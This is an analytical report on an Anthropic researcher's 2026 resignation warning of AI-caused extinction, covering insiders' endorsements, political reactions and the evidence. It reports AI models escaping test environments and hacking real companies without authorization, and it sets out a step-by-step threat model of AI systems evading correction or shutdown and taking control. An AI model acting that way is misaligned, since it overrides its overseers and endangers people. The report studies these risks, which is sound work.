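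Coxon answered Lorenz in an interview with Time, which Gizmodo quotes. He called the word "doomer" "kind of insane", since anyone could look at what the companies' chief executives had said in public. His reply disputes the label but doesn't address the request for evidence. It suggests that he saw his role as drawing attention to these public statements, and Gizmodo reports that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

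Coxon didn't really need documents to support his claim about those beliefs, because anyone who doubted it could ask his colleagues. Hubinger confirmed it within hours, as Forlini herself reports. Internal messages might have been better evidence in one way, since people write more freely when they don't expect an audience. But publishing his colleagues' private fears would have betrayed people he had no quarrel with, and would probably have broken his confidentiality agreements. An anonymous survey of staff at both companies would settle the matter. Replies to a famous post come only from people who choose to reply, so they don't show how many of their colleagues think the concern is overblown.

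The objection is much stronger against the charge that neither company is acting responsibly. Most readers would expect an example of something one of them had done, and Coxon had no such incident to report from Anthropic. If he was objecting to the race itself, the evidence is already public, and he might have avoided some of the criticism by making that objection clearer.

Documents could have helped outsiders a great deal in judging whether AI is as dangerous as Coxon warned. Test results that a company had kept private would be more informative than another expression of fear. Coxon may not have had any, given where he worked, and he had good reason to withhold some material. Details of how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models would help other developers catch up, which would speed up the race he wanted to slow down.

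Forlini's best point is that Coxon gave members of Congress a worrying belief but no findings to follow up on. When Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021, she took thousands of pages of internal research with her, so members could question the company about particular findings.

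## Who endorsed the warning, and which parts of it?

Coxon published no documents, so the credibility of his warning depended largely on how his colleagues responded. Several who still worked at Anthropic or OpenAI publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the people building it think so too, and Amodei and some OpenAI staff said that development should slow down. But Hubinger, Marks and Amodei did not call for a ban or repeat Coxon's charge that the two companies are acting irresponsibly.

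Even this much agreement was unusual. According to paddo, people still working at the companies had kept quiet when safety researchers resigned with similar warnings in the past.

### Evan Hubinger

Hubinger replied almost at once, and the journalist Yashar Ali (2026) had reported the reply by 9:24 that evening in California. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The words "earnestly believe" come from Coxon's third post, so "here" probably refers to that post and not to the whole thread. Hubinger sounded quite different from Coxon on Anthropic's conduct, writing that he believes the company "is trying its best".

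Hubinger's personal estimate was a chance of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Coxon's deadline falls at the end of 2029 or 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, only 3% or 4% would fall before that deadline. Hubinger may expect most of the danger earlier or later, but he gave no breakdown. paddo obscured the difference between the two periods by summarizing the estimate as "over 10% this decade".

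Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track to". This is more useful than his estimate because it describes the state of work he helps to lead. The Washington Times (2026) calls him head of the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways safety methods fail. Other reports call him the alignment science lead, and in either position he would be able to know whether a plan existed.

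Some reporters made the admission sound worse than it was. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one", which drops the word "clearly". TechSpot reported that Hubinger had said the company has no plan for what to do if AI starts killing people, but he was talking about how to make superintelligence safe in the first place. Unlike many others, TechSpot did report that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

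The news site Zeteo asked whether it wasn't Hubinger's job to produce a plan. It more or less is, but the head of a cancer laboratory can work hard on a cure and still admit that nobody has one. Hubinger did not explain in the short post why Anthropic should keep making its models more capable in the meantime, which is the harder question.

### Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic

Marks posted his own thread that night and made clear that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and added that this "could happen in the next few years". That timing is closer to Coxon's deadline than Hubinger's decade is. The Washington Times joined the two statements into one sentence, which presents the timing as part of what developers believe. VandeHei and Allen quote the timing as a separate sentence,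 so it may be Marks's own view.

According to Nolan, he also explained why, writing that nobody can yet align AI dependably and that existing methods merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Like Coxon, he thought companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, but he also named commercial pressure, which Coxon's account of Anthropic leaves out.

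Marks's most quoted line was that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior people see more unreleased results and understand them better. But Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI when they started the company, and many of its earliest recruits probably were too. Those people are now likely to be among its most senior staff, so the pattern could exist even if working there had made nobody more worried. It would be more telling if the same people had grown more afraid over time. VandeHei and Allen's sources did sound increasingly frightened over several months, which suggests that some had.

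Sebastian Benthall, who supports regulating AI but doubts much of the talk about extinction, was puzzled by the phrase "similarly bad outcomes." In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he asked what is similarly bad to human extinction. The phrase probably means a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI, so one could agree with everything in Marks's sentence and still expect most people to live. According to Nolan, AI Impacts, which surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, used similar wording.

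Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton may have meant the whole thread or only its description of what people at the companies believe. paddo, citing Lichtenberg's article, also attributes the phrase to Marks, but the article attributes it only to Benton.

Zeteo also lists Anna Wang and Drake Thomas, both on Anthropic's technical staff, among those who issued warnings within 72 hours of the thread. Wang wrote in a personal capacity. Thomas wrote that he was willing to burn his equity in the company to the ground. According to a reader's comment below the article, he would do so for a 1% improvement in humanity's chances.

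### OpenAI, Google and outside researchers

Two safety employees at OpenAI went further than Hubinger, saying in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down, according to paddo, who does not name them. They may be Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams, the two OpenAI employees on Zeteo's list. Williams works on safety oversight. Wolfe thought literal extinction was possible, but he was also "heartened" by one of the companies building AI.

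Coxon accused only OpenAI and Anthropic, but current and former Google DeepMind employees shared the concern. Zeteo's list includes Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether posting would lead to "(more) trouble". It also names Alex Turner, who used to work there, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before co-founding Resolution, where he is chief scientist. Irving took a more cautious position than Coxon, writing that "we will have to act despite uncertainty".

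Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after the thread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his forecast of what will happen if superintelligence arrives before alignment methods become much sturdier: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". In that case, he wrote, "most people could die", which falls short of extinction. The forecast is conditional, but it is more confident than anything Hubinger wrote, because Christiano expects a loss of control under that condition rather than just considering it possible. He can also question OpenAI's decisions from a board seat, which Coxon never had.

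Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. He left Google in 2023, so he has no employer's product to promote. In another BBC appearance, which Benthall describes, Hinton said that anyone wondering what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". As Benthall noticed, this is a different worry, since chickens are in no danger of extinction but have no say in what happens to them.

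Far more people had supported slowing down, or at least being able to, before Coxon wrote his warning. In July, after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300 and says senior researchers at Meta also signed.

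The replies to the thread are hard to count as independent opinions. Borrowing a term from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, paddo called them a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once others have made it safe to do so. Lichtenberg raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because so many others seem to hold it. Hubinger replied too early to have been influenced by a crowd, but it is harder to rule that out for people who joined in two or three days later, when the thread was all over the news.

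### Dario Amodei

On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. He didn't say in the quoted remark where they disagree, but one difference is clear from his essay of the previous day, in which he wanted to slow down without halting training.

Amodei was in some ways blunter than Coxon. Coxon had written that executives tone down their fears to sound sensible, while Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the speed of progress a "warning sign". The year before, he had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

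paddo's verdict was that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh about the cost, since Amodei was about to ask investors to buy shares in his company, and some of them might have preferred not to hear that the industry had been lying. But it is a fair warning against treating his remark as support for the whole thread. Someone can agree with most of what a critic says and reject the part about his own company.

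### Who agreed with what

The table compares the main endorsements with the four claims in Coxon's thread. A blank means the person's reported remarks did not address that claim.

| Endorser | (a) AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | (b) They are right to fear this | (c) Anthropic and OpenAI are acting irresponsibly | (d) A slowdown, or even a ban, may be necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
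| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, above 10% within ten years | Says Anthropic "is trying its best" | |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Yes, especially senior staff | Yes, no reliable way to align AI | | |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | "Broadly accurate" | | | |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Broadly agrees | Yes | | Slowdown, without halting training |
| Two OpenAI safety staff | | | | Companies should slow down |
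| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | | Extinction is possible | | |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | | Yes, if superintelligence comes before better alignment | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | | Yes, 10% is reasonable | | |

Nobody in the table clearly endorses (c), and the one person who addressed it defended Anthropic. The others' silence is weak evidence of disagreement, because employees who think their company is behaving irresponsibly have an obvious reason not to post about it. Still, without clear endorsements, readers have to rely on Coxon's word much more for this accusation than for his description of his colleagues' fears.

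No one in the table asks for a ban, either. Hubinger's reply made headlines alongside Coxon's resignation, but the two men wanted different things. As Stanciuc pointed out, they disagreed about the argument that stopping would leave AI to whoever worries about it least. Hubinger thought this was a good enough reason to stay, but Coxon thought it was too weak to justify continuing his work.

The support for (b) carries more weight on some points than others. These people are experts on whether anyone can control a very capable AI system, but whether such a system could then kill every human being also depends on other fields. Benthall gives the example of an engineered virus. Its feasibility is a question for biologists, and researchers who test AI models have no special knowledge of it.

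### Official responses and dissent

Anthropic responded to Coxon by telling CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. It could hardly have denied the fears he described without contradicting its own alignment lead and, within days, its chief executive. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo.

On 13 September, paddo reported that nobody senior at the two companies had said Coxon was wrong. Some people may well have thought so, but an engineer who considered the warning overblown had little to gain by arguing with Hubinger in front of tens of millions of readers. Coxon himself had written that many people at OpenAI did not take the stakes to heart. A remark attributed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling the thread "outlandish" also circulated, but paddo could not find its source.

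The open dissent came from outsiders. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim of approaching extinction "absolutely preposterous" and suggested that Coxon's workplace had distorted his judgment. The Daily Wire (2026) complained that a "random guy" was appearing on television as an expert, and argued that breaking into Hugging Face is very different from hacking critical infrastructure. That is true, though Coxon had offered the incident as a warning of worse to come.

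*The contagion of fear* (2026), a post on the software engineer Bryan Cantrill's blog, The Observation Deck, is about how alarm spreads. It opens with a prank from Cantrill's first year at university. He and some fellow computer science students walked into a lab full of people writing term papers and announced that a virus was loose. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not calm them down. The victims had good reason to believe the warning, since the pranksters knew more about computers than they did. Hubinger's job title has a similar effect on people who cannot judge his claim for themselves.

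But Cantrill and his friends knew there was no virus, and Hamiel does not accuse Coxon of lying. He suggests that people who spend years among colleagues with the same fear come to find it obvious. That could apply to Hubinger and Marks as well, and it is a better objection than calling them frauds. One way to check it is to look at the AI Impacts survey, which went to machine learning researchers generally. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. That is lower than Hubinger's figure but far from zero, so working inside a frontier company cannot fully explain the fear.

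### Was it marketing?

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. Many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or, in Axios' words, "a calculated dose of fear marketing". Benthall also remarked that the alarm had come conveniently just before the share sales.

Critics suspect two motives. One is to raise the companies' valuations, on the theory that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to make a lot of money. The other is to invite regulation that protects the companies already in the lead. If the law required every developer to pay for months of outside testing, Anthropic could afford it, but a small competitor might not be able to.

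The argument over regulation began before the thread. In August, the technology investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the notoriously slow American offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that rules would cripple AI, but a weaker one to the charge that they would protect incumbents, because an industry can thrive while its largest firms keep newcomers out.

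Coxon answered the marketing charge by pointing to the Anthropic shares he had given up. This is a good defense of him, but it does not apply to the people who backed him. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Amodei all still worked at Anthropic and presumably stood to gain from the share sale.

VandeHei and Allen replied that insiders see unreleased models, so it is "reckless not to take them seriously". The alarm they heard in months of interviews deserves some weight, although people may adjust what they say to journalists. The other Axios article adds that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had all given similar estimates before. This makes it unlikely that a company invented the danger to sell shares in 2026, but executives can still choose to repeat a long-held belief when it helps their company.

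Axios also asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. No airline would advertise that way. But passengers can avoid a dangerous plane, while nobody can avoid extinction by declining to buy Claude or Anthropic's shares, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. An investor might even reason that the shares will be worth a fortune if the world survives and that nothing will have any value if it doesn't.

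### Telling sincerity from interest

A sincere company and a cynical one might both issue warnings in September, but their behavior should differ more when a warning costs them money or when they could make money by exaggerating it.

Anthropic's prospectus, which had to describe the company's business and risks to investors, is therefore good evidence. If talk of extinction raised the share price, one would expect to find plenty of it there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus in October and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. This counts against the marketing theory, since Anthropic seems to have thought that investors would rather not hear about the risk. Commercial interest may instead have led Anthropic to tone down its language, which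 fits Coxon's claim that executives do this in public.

Mowshowitz also found that the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger fears superintelligence produced in just this way. Anthropic could sincerely share his fear and still believe it has to go ahead, but investors were reading much more about the opportunity than about the fear.

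Giving up progress would be more convincing evidence of a company's sincerity than any statement. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. Yet on 28 August OpenAI had also started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with access like an employee's) whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but its refusal is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a company that honestly feared careless rivals would refuse too.

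Lobbying offers another test of the theory about protecting incumbents, since a company trying to shut out competitors should want rules that are expensive to follow. In October a draft AI bill of Anthropic's leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than another proposal, the Frontier Act. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Overriding state law would ease the burden on small developers as well as on Anthropic, so it is a poor way to keep them out. It is also hard to reconcile with Coxon's remark that the companies were "begging to be regulated". Zeteo says that OpenAI spends millions lobbying against greater regulation, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

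Anthropic went public in November. Soon afterwards, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that had helped to create it. The flotation also gave employees' shares a market price. In September, Zeteo had asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really burn their equity once the flotation brought in billions. Employees could answer much more convincingly by giving up a large part of their shares, or by campaigning for a rule likely to reduce the shares' value, than by posting on X again.

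## Why did the warning spread, and how did politicians react?

Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views on X within about a day, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post explaining his resignation from OpenAI. Coxon's thread probably spread further mainly because senior colleagues immediately confirmed what Coxon had written and the public had already turned against the AI industry. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action, while President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax.

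### How many people saw it?

Coxon posted his warning on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. The post had over 110 million views the next day, according to Axios, over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Fortune, and 169 million on 13 September, according to paddo. Most of the views therefore came in the first two days, before Amodei published his essay.

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, so the same person can be counted twice. But Fortune's summary of an Associated Press story said that 100 million people had seen the posts. Lichtenberg went further and treated the views as 100 million accounts showing that the public was ready to hear the warning. Some of those users surely scrolled past the posts, and others thought the warning was nonsense.

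X also counts views of each post separately. Mills gave her figure for the first of the seven posts, which announced the resignation. Coxon's famous sentence is in the third, so many people who saw the announcement may have read the sentence only later, in the news.

The count is still useful for comparing Coxon's thread with earlier posts on the same site, because it exaggerates the audience for all of them.

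### Two earlier resignations

Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's post had roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts after 48 hours. Coxon's had about 150 times as many views in slightly less time.

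Both men were better placed than Coxon to judge whether safety methods worked. Sharma's research had included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" and concludes that the argument was not obviously what set Coxon apart.

Coxon's wording mattered more than this suggests. Leike's best-known line is about one company's priorities, and a reader could take it for an office dispute. Sharma's farewell, which Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes as full of poetry, attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not only to AI or bioweapons, so it is hard to tell what Sharma wanted readers to fear. Coxon said who is afraid, of what, and by when, in one sentence that anyone could repeat.

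Clear wording doesn't fully explain why the warning spread, though. The 2023 statement on extinction was just as short, and the heads of the leading companies had signed it.

### Confirmation by colleagues

The earlier resignations also lacked public agreement from a senior colleague who stayed in the job. Axios thought that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". The company could describe a departing employee as disgruntled or mistaken, but it could hardly say that about Hubinger, whom it employs to lead alignment science.

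Mowshowitz's idea of a preference cascade helps to explain why the replies came so quickly. Suppose four researchers at a company all privately think that AI could kill everyone. The first will say so in public whatever the others do. The second will speak once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and the fourth once three have. Until the first speaks, all four stay quiet, and each may feel alone in worrying. Once the first does, the others follow by the end of the night, though none of them has changed their mind.

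If the second researcher is on holiday, nobody replies to the first one's post, and the company looks calm even though its staff are just as worried. A small difference in who responds can therefore decide whether a resignation passes unnoticed or looks like a revolt. This could partly explain why Sharma's warning didn't spread in February, although nobody has shown that Anthropic's staff were equally worried then.

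It also mattered that the colleagues replied on X, where reporters could watch Hubinger and Marks agree with Coxon in real time. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as the place where people in AI debate their own news, often before journalists have caught up.

A preference cascade explains the insiders' reaction better than the public's, because most people who saw the thread had no hidden opinion about superintelligence to reveal. For the public, Lichtenberg suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People repeat a claim they have heard, and it seems more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can happen as easily to true claims as to false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

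Since Hubinger replied on the first night, the view counts can't show how far the thread would have traveled without him.

### Incidents, data centers and publicity

The Hugging Face incident in July had made the danger easier to picture, because Coxon could point to it as a real example of AI acting of its own volition. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) quotes an interview in which he asked people to imagine far more capable systems with "the same independent volition", which he said "could cause extreme havoc".

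But the July open letter is evidence against this explanation. It came soon after the OpenAI models escaped, yet Lichtenberg says it drew nothing like the political response to Coxon. If the escape had been enough to cause that response, the letter should have drawn a stronger one. Perhaps its request was too mild to alarm anyone.

Lichtenberg's own explanation focuses mainly on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Hardly anyone was campaigning against them when Leike resigned. Polling by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found that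 at least 71% opposed having a data center nearby, which made data centers less popular than nuclear plants.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the AI industry, but over the summer they moved to pause or restrict it.

People who are angry about their electricity bills probably already distrust the AI companies, even if they don't believe that AI will kill everyone, and Coxon was accusing two of those companies of gambling with people's lives. This explanation also fits the timing better than the others. Leike posted before the mood had changed, and Sharma posted just as it was changing.

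Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that most people find AI only modestly useful, as a cleverer search engine. It suggests that instead of laughing at the idea that AI could end humanity, as one might expect, these people ask the companies why they are racing to build something so dangerous.

Publicity is a weaker explanation. Coxon's advance interview with the Wall Street Journal and a public relations firm's alleged help could explain some of the early coverage and his many television appearances, but not easily the 150 million views in two days. Companies with far larger publicity budgets struggle to get that much attention.

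Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg notes that a post can take off because of when an algorithm showed it to people or which accounts happened to share it first. It isn't possible to say how much Hubinger and the data centers each contributed, because nobody can observe how the warning would have spread without them.

### Congress

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously" (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*). Representative Ted Lieu of California renewed his push for a bill requiring a human-operated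 "kill switch" in AI systems.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, sought the strongest measures. He had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centers. Now he announced that he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would introduce legislation "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether", and he invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Coxon had said only that a temporary ban might be necessary. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was an unlikely ally for Sanders. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported that both men thought unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington was too slow.

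Some Republicans in Congress were also alarmed. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a "special session on AI". Nathaniel Moran of Texas was more cautious and wanted lawmakers to address the risks in a "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" way that would still let the technology thrive.

Ted Cruz's reaction was the most surprising, because the Texas senator is one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. His support could matter a great deal to any bill, because he chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government has AI safety researchers.

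Cruz knew about the danger before Coxon's warning. On "The View" on 9 September, he recalled Elon Musk telling him that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) traces that conversation to Cruz's podcast in January, when Musk said it might happen within five to ten years. Coxon's thread gave Cruz no new estimate, but it made the old one a subject for daytime television. Lichtenberg calls this kind of change a shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions that a politician can safely express at a given time.

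The alarm did not lead to quick legislation. Solender reported that Congress was at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI, but House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to back it.

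Not every Democrat believed Coxon. A senior Democratic lawmaker told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from learning about AI themselves.

There were calls for action in Europe too. According to Lichtenberg, a former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the European Union was asking for global rules.

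### The White House and Elon Musk

Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. His priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Three days later he accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not say what kind, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported.

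Trump was blunter on 14 September, when he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026). He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he called these fears a "hoax", a word his critics picked up.

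The post argues that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. This reasonably answers worries about fraud or careless security, because punishing one company can deter others. But it is a poor answer to Coxon's fear of an accident that causes human extinction, since no one could be prosecuted afterwards.

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, also doubted the warning. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reported that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". According to The Daily Wire, he wanted Anthropic's share sale halted until the whistleblower's claims had been fully investigated. A halt would have worked against the company's supposed aim of using the claims to sell shares.

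Republicans in Congress did not all follow the president. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that others saw the warnings as a money grab. The doubters seemed to trust the technology but not the companies building it. So although distrust of AI companies probably helped Coxon with the public, it gave some politicians a reason to dismiss him.

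Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's plan to slow down soon after it appeared, as did Altman. The endorsement commits Musk to little until somebody asks xAI to slow down. In a podcast on 14 September, Musk called the danger "very significant" and said that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, was suspicious of this sudden agreement among executives. He called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its models.

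### Did the thread change public opinion?

Polls on data centers show the clearest change over time, but opinion had turned about six months before Coxon resigned, so he can't have caused the change. Those polls also covered buildings and electricity rates, and someone can object to both without thinking about extinction.

To show that Coxon made people more afraid of AI, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after 8 September. Even then, his effect would be hard to separate from that of GPT-6 Astra or Amodei's essay, both released within a week of the thread.

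## How could AI kill everyone, and what has been observed?

Coxon's warning rests on the argument that AI will speed up its own development until it far surpasses people, and that some of the resulting systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and nobody will be able to stop them. By late 2026 there was good evidence for parts of this. AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and models under test had broken into real companies that nobody had asked them to attack. But those models were trying to pass tests, and no one has shown how an AI system would go on to kill everyone.

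### The argument step by step

Joe Benton, a member of Anthropic's safety team until he left the company in late August, had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Three days after the thread, he set out the reasoning more fully in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. He thinks that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person, with "drives and desires" unlike those of their overseers and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. "Humanity may not survive this transition," he wrote.

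Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so its capabilities grow faster.
2. AI systems become better than people at hacking, science and persuasion.
3. Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
4. People fail to notice this in time, or notice and cannot stop it.
5. The systems gain enough power to take control from humanity for good, or to kill everyone.

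The argument applies even to an AI that hates no one. Suppose a system is trying to keep a score as high as it can. People are obstacles because they might correct the score or shut the system down, and a more capable system could do more to stop them.

Someone can accept the early steps and still doubt the last one. The steps also affect each other. If AI speeds up research only slightly, superhuman systems might still arrive, but people would have more time to learn how to align and monitor them.

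### AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much of its development work the company was handing over to Claude. It uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says, "We are not there yet." According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and by May Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software.

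Like OpenAI's count of agent workdays, these figures measure the amount of work, not the speed of research. A model may write three hundred lines of code where a good engineer would write fifty.

The same month, METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations (METR, 2026). But on a more open-ended research problem, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

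The best evidence on this step came in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

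The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent jump look larger than it was.

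METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

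Hamiel wrote in September that there was no evidence for recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate is good evidence for it if the term means AI speeding up AI research, as Amodei uses it. The estimate is weaker evidence for a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, which was Hamiel's main doubt.

A fast takeoff requires each speedup in AI research to lead to further speedups. If AI doubled the speed of research only once, ten years' worth of progress would take five years. If the speed doubled again every year, the same progress would take about two and a half. METR's figures don't show which is closer to the truth, although Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

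METR thought that the automation of AI research was already approaching a level that calls for more caution. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

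### Hacking, science and persuasion

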